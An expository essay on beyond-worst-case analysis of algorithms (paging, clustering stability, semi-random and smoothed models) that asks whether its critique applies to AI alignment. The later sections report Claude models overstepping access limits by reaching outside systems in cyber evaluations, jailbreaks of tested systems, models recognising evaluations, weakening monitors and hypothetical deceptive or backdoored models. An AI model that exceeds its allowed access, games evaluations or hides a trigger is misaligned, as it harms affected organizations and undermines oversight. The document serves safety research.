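The bound in terms of M is a parameterized guarantee, which depends on a measured property of the input as well as its size. The 30-chapter volume that Roughgarden edited in 2020 covers such guarantees in its first part, on refinements of worst-case analysis. The second part covers conditions under which hard problems become easy, the third covers semi-random models, and the fourth covers smoothed analysis. The fifth applies these ideas to machine learning and statistics, and the sixth applies them to subjects such as auctions and social networks.

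Roughgarden's main example of a parameterized guarantee is about paging. A computer divides its data into blocks called pages and keeps up to k of them in a small, fast memory called the cache. When a program requests a page that is not in the cache, a page fault occurs, and the computer has to fetch the page from slower memory. If the cache is full, it also has to remove another page. The least recently used policy (LRU) removes the page that has gone longest without a request, and first-in first-out (FIFO) removes the page that entered the cache first. LRU usually causes fewer faults in practice because programs tend to return to pages they used recently.

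Worst-case analysis cannot show this difference. With k + 1 pages in use, at least one is always missing from the cache, and an adversary can keep requesting a missing page. Every request then causes a fault under any policy that makes no random choices, so LRU and FIFO both have a worst-case fault rate of 100%. A policy that knew the future would have a fault rate of at most 1/k on the same requests.

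In 2005 Albers, Favrholdt and Giel solved this problem by measuring how much the requests repeat themselves. Let f(n) be the largest number of different pages allowed in any n consecutive requests. If f grows slowly, programs mostly reuse the same pages. Let f^-1(k+1) be the length of the shortest window that can contain k + 1 different pages. Under a mild condition on the shape of f, the long-run fault rate of LRU is at most

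(k - 1) / (f^-1(k+1) - 2),

and no policy without random choices can guarantee a lower rate.

The proof of the upper bound divides the requests into blocks with k - 1 faults each. Under LRU, a block and the requests just before and after it contain at least k + 1 different pages. This is clear if all the faults are on different new pages. If the same page causes two faults, LRU must have removed it in between, which happens only after requests for k other pages. The block and these two requests therefore make up at least f^-1(k+1) requests, so the block contains at least f^-1(k+1) - 2. Dividing the k - 1 faults by this length gives the formula. The argument fails for FIFO because requesting a page already in the cache does not delay that page's removal.

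Suppose f(n) is the square root of n, rounded up. Then the shortest window that can contain k + 1 different pages has length k^2 + 1, and the formula bounds the fault rate by (k - 1)/(k^2 - 1) = 1/(k + 1). For a cache of 10,000 pages, this bound is about 0.01%. Roughgarden's text gives a looser bound of 1%. If the requests are unrestricted, f(n) = n and the bound is 100%, the same as in worst-case analysis.

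A small example, which Roughgarden sets as an exercise, shows that FIFO can exceed the fault rate guaranteed for LRU. A cache holds four pages, and a program repeatedly requests pages 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, 0. The shortest window with five different pages has length 7, so the formula guarantees LRU a fault rate of at most 3/5, or 60%. LRU always keeps page 0 and, once the cache is full, faults on four of every eight requests, a rate of 50%. FIFO regularly removes page 0 just before the program needs it again, and faults on five of every eight requests, a rate of 62.5%.

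The theorem ranks the policies correctly, but it does not show that LRU is much better than FIFO. Another of Roughgarden's exercises gives an upper bound of k/(f^-1(k+1) - 1) on FIFO's fault rate. In the square-root example this is 1/k, which for a cache of 10,000 pages is almost identical to LRU's 1/(k + 1). Any larger advantage of LRU in practice must come from patterns in the requests that f does not capture. But f is easy to measure, since anyone with a log of page requests can count the different pages in each window.

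### Stable clustering and semi-random models

Many optimization problems are NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, this result implies that for many of these problems, it is NP-hard to find approximations even slightly better than those given by semidefinite programming, a standard technique. The proof settles many questions about the limits of approximation on worst-case inputs, but leaves open how hard typical inputs are.

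Clustering, the task of dividing data into groups of similar items, shows how different the two can be. In one version, the goal is to choose a fixed number of data points as centres that minimise the total distance from each point to its nearest centre. This problem is NP-hard, yet simple algorithms regularly find sensible groups in real data. Roughgarden discusses an explanation credited to Naftali Tishby, that clustering is "hard only when it doesn't matter". If the data contain no clear groups, the best clustering may be hard to find, but it also has little use.

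Perturbation stability makes this idea precise. An input is stable if the best clustering stays the same when the distances change by up to a given factor. Suppose we divide the points 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line into two groups. The best choice is {0, 1} and {10, 11}, with a total distance of 2. If every distance can grow by up to a factor of two, this total is still at most 4, while the total for any other division is at least 9. With the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, dividing them into {0, 1} and {2, 3} gives the same total as {0} and {1, 2, 3}, so a tiny change can decide which is best. Many problems have polynomial-time algorithms for inputs above some threshold of stability, and some of these algorithms are similar to the ones people already use.

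It is hard to know whether real data are stable. Roughgarden acknowledges that such conditions are not necessarily easy to check and rest on a plausible story about real inputs. Checking stability directly would require knowing the best clustering, which is what the user is trying to find. Earlier work on the simplex method had a similar problem. Some of its bounds depend on the smallest non-zero slack at any corner, and Bach and colleagues note that the resulting parameter is NP-hard to compute. By contrast, a solver can estimate mean width.

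Semi-random models, like smoothed analysis, combine randomness with an adversary, but the adversary can also change the input after the random step. In the planted clique problem, each pair of 10,000 people is connected with probability 1/2, and then every pair within a hidden group of 1,000 is connected. The task is to find the group. Its members have about 5,500 connections each and everyone else has about 5,000, so an algorithm can pick the people with the most connections.

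In the semi-random version, an adversary may delete any connection that is not inside the group. If the adversary cuts every link between the group and everyone else, members have 999 connections each and outsiders have about 4,500, so the simple algorithm picks only outsiders, even though the deletions seem to make the group more obvious. An algorithm that withstands such changes relies less on the exact distribution, which protects against the overfitting that average-case analysis can encourage. It still depends on the rules for the adversary, which are hard to test because data from a real social network don't record which connections arose by chance and which ones somebody removed.

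## Does the critique apply to AI alignment?

Some AI alignment researchers ask for worst-case guarantees. The history of the simplex method seems to be evidence against asking for them, because a worst-case bound made a good algorithm look bad. How far the comparison holds depends on what "worst case" means, and Paul Christiano, who directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has used the term to mean two different things.

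### Christiano's two uses of "worst case"

For Christiano in 2018, a worst-case guarantee meant one that holds for all inputs. Good average performance on the training data is not enough, because a powerful system that fails catastrophically could quickly do irreversible damage. The guarantee covers only malign failures, in which the system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. In a benign failure, the system performs badly on something unfamiliar, and Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out such failures in the worst case.

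This standard still considers the worst case over all inputs, but it counts only one kind of failure, so it is weaker than it sounds. Christiano also thought it might be achievable, because a malign failure takes intelligence, and training builds intelligence only into parts of a model that do something on the training data. Researchers who can look inside the model may therefore be able to observe those parts while they are active. But the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. If a system guesses people's preferences slightly wrong and then searches all strategies for the one that best fits the guess, a small error leads it to pursue the wrong goal competently.

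Testing alone cannot give such a guarantee. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of testing then finds about two dozen failures, and a thousand times as much testing finds only ten more.

By 2021 Christiano was also using "worst case" for a research method. A researcher proposes a way to train AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the training produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If anyone can, the researcher rejects the proposal, even if the story is unlikely to come true. For example, suppose developers train an AI to choose plans whose predicted results look good to humans on video. The AI might find a plan to hack the cameras and show people convincing fake footage. Christiano was not sure this would ever happen, but he found no contradiction in it and kept looking for a better proposal.

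Christiano acknowledged a real and big difference between this and what theorists usually do. A theorist's worst case might be a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, and the theorist can specify every point and line in it. Nobody can specify a story about the world that completely, so people have to judge whether it is plausible. He considered the difference mostly one of degree, and pointed out that modern cryptography also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret.

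The critique of worst-case analysis has less force against the research method than against the guarantee. Of the three goals Roughgarden distinguishes, the method serves the search for new algorithms, where worst-case analysis has done best. But it can also lead researchers to reject useful algorithms. If they had applied it to linear programming in 1972, they would have rejected the simplex method and looked for something else. They would eventually have found interior-point methods, but until then they would have had no good way to solve linear programs.

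The guarantee over all inputs is the more natural target. People who ignore the simplex method's worst case rely on four premises, usually without stating them:

- Bad inputs are rare and isolated.
- Nobody and nothing searches for them.
- A failure does limited damage, and the user can recover from it.
- Testers can measure typical performance.

These four assumptions are mostly reasonable for linear programming, although no one has proved that bad inputs are isolated when the programs are sparse. All four are less reasonable for AI systems.

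### Rare failures that cluster

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. To look for more, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million, mainly for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of about one per 120 million transcripts.

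This figure is hard to interpret as a failure rate, because in most of the transcripts the model probably had no way to reach an outside system. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations with possible internet access found three of the four, or about one per 47,000 transcripts.

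The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a far higher rate when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

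Serious failures are therefore rare overall but common in certain situations. They resemble the toy example in which the algorithm's bad interval is wider than the noise, so adding noise does not help. A hacking task remains one when slightly reworded, so small random changes to the instructions would probably not have prevented these incidents.

### Who searches for bad inputs

Roughgarden's exception for security covers servers under attack. AI systems are in a similar position because some users deliberately look for inputs that defeat the safety rules, whereas nobody gains much by making an airline's linear program slow. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, says that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak,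 a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. This is a large improvement, but the rarity of bad inputs offers little protection if a skilled tester can find one in an afternoon.

Many jailbreaks would count as benign failures in Christiano's sense, because the behaviour serves an outside attacker. A misaligned AI could also search for weaknesses for its own ends, a case Buck Shlegeris discusses in a 2021 essay, *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposals, the AI will probably find a harmful plan that they miss. This is true even though only a tiny fraction of possible plans are harmful, because the AI is looking for exactly those. For the same reason, blocking only some of its routes achieves little.

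Shlegeris contrasts this with the training process, which does not try to produce a harmful model. If half of the models that training might produce are aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one is about half. The risk from training depends on how common bad models are, and showing that one exists proves little. A sensible measure of risk would therefore average over the models that training might produce, but assume that each misaligned model takes the worst action available to it. Shlegeris admits confusing the two arguments until shortly before writing the essay.

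Training can still favour bad models even if it isn't designed to. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano points out that an AI with the goal of being deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in evaluations. If training happened to produce this goal, the good scores would reinforce it.

No one knows how strong this pressure is. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, based on an October 2025 talk by AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, describes two extreme possibilities, modelled on the five worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described for complexity theory in 1995. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. Safety measures must then withstand the worst case, and partial solutions create a false sense of security. In "Basinland", training tends to settle into one of many stable patterns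 of behaviour, called basins of attraction. Developers have to start near a good one, and several imperfect methods can together be enough.

The critique of worst-case analysis carries over much better to Basinland. But Irving says that nobody knows which world is real, and that the answer may depend on how developers train and deploy AI. Even if developers are in Basinland, they may not know it.

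### An adversary with limits

An adversary may have some power but be unable to choose its inputs precisely. Suppose a learner is trying to find an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. In each round the adversary presents a number, the learner predicts whether it lies above or below the threshold, and the adversary reveals the answer. An unrestricted adversary can always present the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie, and declare the prediction wrong. Either answer is consistent with the earlier ones and leaves half the interval, so a learner that makes no random choices can be made wrong in every round.

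Now suppose the adversary must draw each number from a probability distribution with a density at most 100 times the uniform one, so it can concentrate on no less than one percent of the range. If the learner always bets on the larger part of the remaining interval, each mistake at least halves it. The learner already knows the answer for numbers outside the interval, so it can only make mistakes on numbers inside. The chance that the next number falls inside is under 10% after 10 halvings and under 0.01% after 20. Over a million rounds, the learner makes fewer than 28 mistakes on average, compared with a million against the unrestricted adversary.

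Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari had suggested in *Online Learning* (2011) that random noise might rescue learning problems that are hopeless in the worst case. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nika Haghtalab, Tim Roughgarden and Abhishek Shetty prove a general result of this kind. Their adversary can choose each distribution after seeing everything that has happened so far, and its answers need not fit any threshold. The learner's score is its regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule in hindsight. For T rounds and a density limit of K times uniform, the expected regret is at most about

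√( T · d · ln(TK/d) ) + d · ln(TK/d),

where d measures the richness of the set of rules and equals 1 for thresholds. With a million rounds and K = 100, this is about 4,300, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors.

The proof compares the adversary's numbers with a larger pool of independent, uniformly random ones. If the pool has somewhat more than K numbers for each round, it can be built so that it almost certainly contains every number the adversary draws. So if the pool's numbers rarely land in a small danger zone fixed in advance, the adversary's numbers rarely land there either.

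Limits on concentration do not always help this much. Haghtalab and colleagues also study a problem in which an algorithm assigns a plus or minus sign to each arriving vector, trying to keep the running total small. If the adversary can favour some directions over others, it can still make the total grow at the worst-case rate, even under a density limit that keeps the algorithm's losses small in the threshold problem.

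Attackers of AI systems usually face no such limit, since someone who types a prompt can choose every character. Developers could add randomness themselves, as simplex solvers do, but this works only if the dangerous inputs are sparse enough for the noise to miss them. The threshold learner also makes a couple of dozen mistakes and is given the right answer after each one, which is acceptable only if none of the mistakes is disastrous.

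### When one failure is too many

A simplex run that takes too long wastes computing time. The user can stop it and switch to an interior-point method. An AI failure may be harder to undo, and a very low failure rate is then less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a system fails at random once in a billion uses, and people use it a billion times. The chance of at least one failure is

1 - (1 - 10^-9)^(10^9) ≈ 63%.

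If each failure wastes an hour, the average loss is about four millionths of a second per use, and nobody needs a worst-case guarantee. But a 63% chance of at least one failure is intolerable if a single failure could kill millions of people. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but copies of a model share the same weights, so one trigger could make many of them fail at once.

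People disagree about whether much of the danger comes from rare failures. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90% confident that current AIs try to do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If so, RohanS gives an 80% chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligence, but still puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from the remaining inputs above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. On that view, the most dangerous systems' failures would not be confined to rare inputs, so studying typical behaviour might expose them, unless they hid their goals.

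### Tests that the model recognizes

Decades of use on real linear programs have shown that the simplex method is fast, and measuring it does not change the number of steps it takes. AI models, however, can often tell that they may be in a test. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes current systems as fully aware that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that considering this made the model behave better, but it leaves testers with very few observations of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

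Observing models in real use would avoid the problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with simulated deployment, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. However, AISI finds that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

Even perfectly realistic tests provide little evidence about very rare failures. If 10,000 tests produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take about three billion tests.

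### From failure stories to probabilities

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this last problem by trying to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. Let M be the model, D a distribution over inputs, and C a detector that gives 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The probability of a catastrophe is the expected value of C(M(x)) when x is drawn from D, so this is average-case analysis with C(M(x)) as the quantity averaged.

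An estimate can come from the model's structure. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only if 20 features are active together, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If they are independent, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)^20 = 10^-40, far too low for random tests to trigger one. Even a rough estimate can be useful, because a model that behaves safely only when it classifies its input as training should occasionally misclassify, which would make its probability of catastrophe much higher than a safe model's, though still tiny.

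ARC acknowledges that computing accurate estimates is NP-hard in general. It hopes for estimates that use all the information the training process used, which does not require accuracy in the worst case. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a procedure that searches for the distribution D with the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, while training the model M to reduce that probability. Like smoothed analysis, this maximizes an expected value over distributions, but it sets no fixed limit on how narrowly D can concentrate.

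To measure progress, ARC formulated the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for any type of network there is an estimator that, given a short explanation of the network's structure, is at least as accurate as random sampling in the same computing time. The estimator has to work "mechanistically", which means it must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. In the 2025 version, an explanation must exist for every setting of the network's weights, but the error is averaged over random contexts. ARC now also uses an average-case version, in which the estimator only has to match sampling on average over random networks.

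ARC expects its algorithms to do substantially better on trained networks than any worst-case bound it can prove, because trained networks have structure to exploit. The simplex method is known for a similar gap between theory and practice. ARC is less sure about speed, and for one class of partly trained networks it sees reasons why its method might be either slower or faster than sampling.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) proves the principle for one kind of network. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are simple networks that pass numbers through a series of layers. When the weights are random and the layer width n is large enough, ARC's algorithm estimates the average output about n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy. In experiments with four hidden layers of width 256, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling.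 It could also sometimes estimate, with an error under 30%, probabilities 100 times smaller than a similar amount of sampling could detect. On actual hardware, it is often slower than sampling because ARC has not optimized the code.

The theorem has the same weakness as Borgwardt's result on random linear programs, because it averages over random networks, which nobody deploys. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher suggests treating a trained network as a typical draw from a more structured distribution. Finding that structure in the finished weights may be impossible, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn how it works. ARC therefore plans to record the structure as training creates it. The researcher is content to learn about real-world inputs by ordinary sampling because, apart from possible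 data poisoning, nothing has optimized them to fool people, as training may have done with a model's weights.

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that the plan will work. Suppose a model turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three appear together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, they appear in 2 of every 10,000, which is 25 million times as often. How the properties correlate is a fact about the world that the model's weights may not reveal. ARC replies that it only needs to know as much as the model does, but after a year at ARC, Matolcsi could not work out exactly what that means.

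A deceptive model could also misbehave only when it receives a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Any distribution the testers construct would give the right factors an extremely low probability. Matolcsi also complained that ARC's early method did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that draws more samples where failures are likely. The 2026 result only partly addresses this complaint, because it compares against plain sampling, not importance sampling.

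Christiano presents ARC's work as a backup plan. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He thinks everything a neural network does very likely has a good explanation, but that finding the explanation is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.
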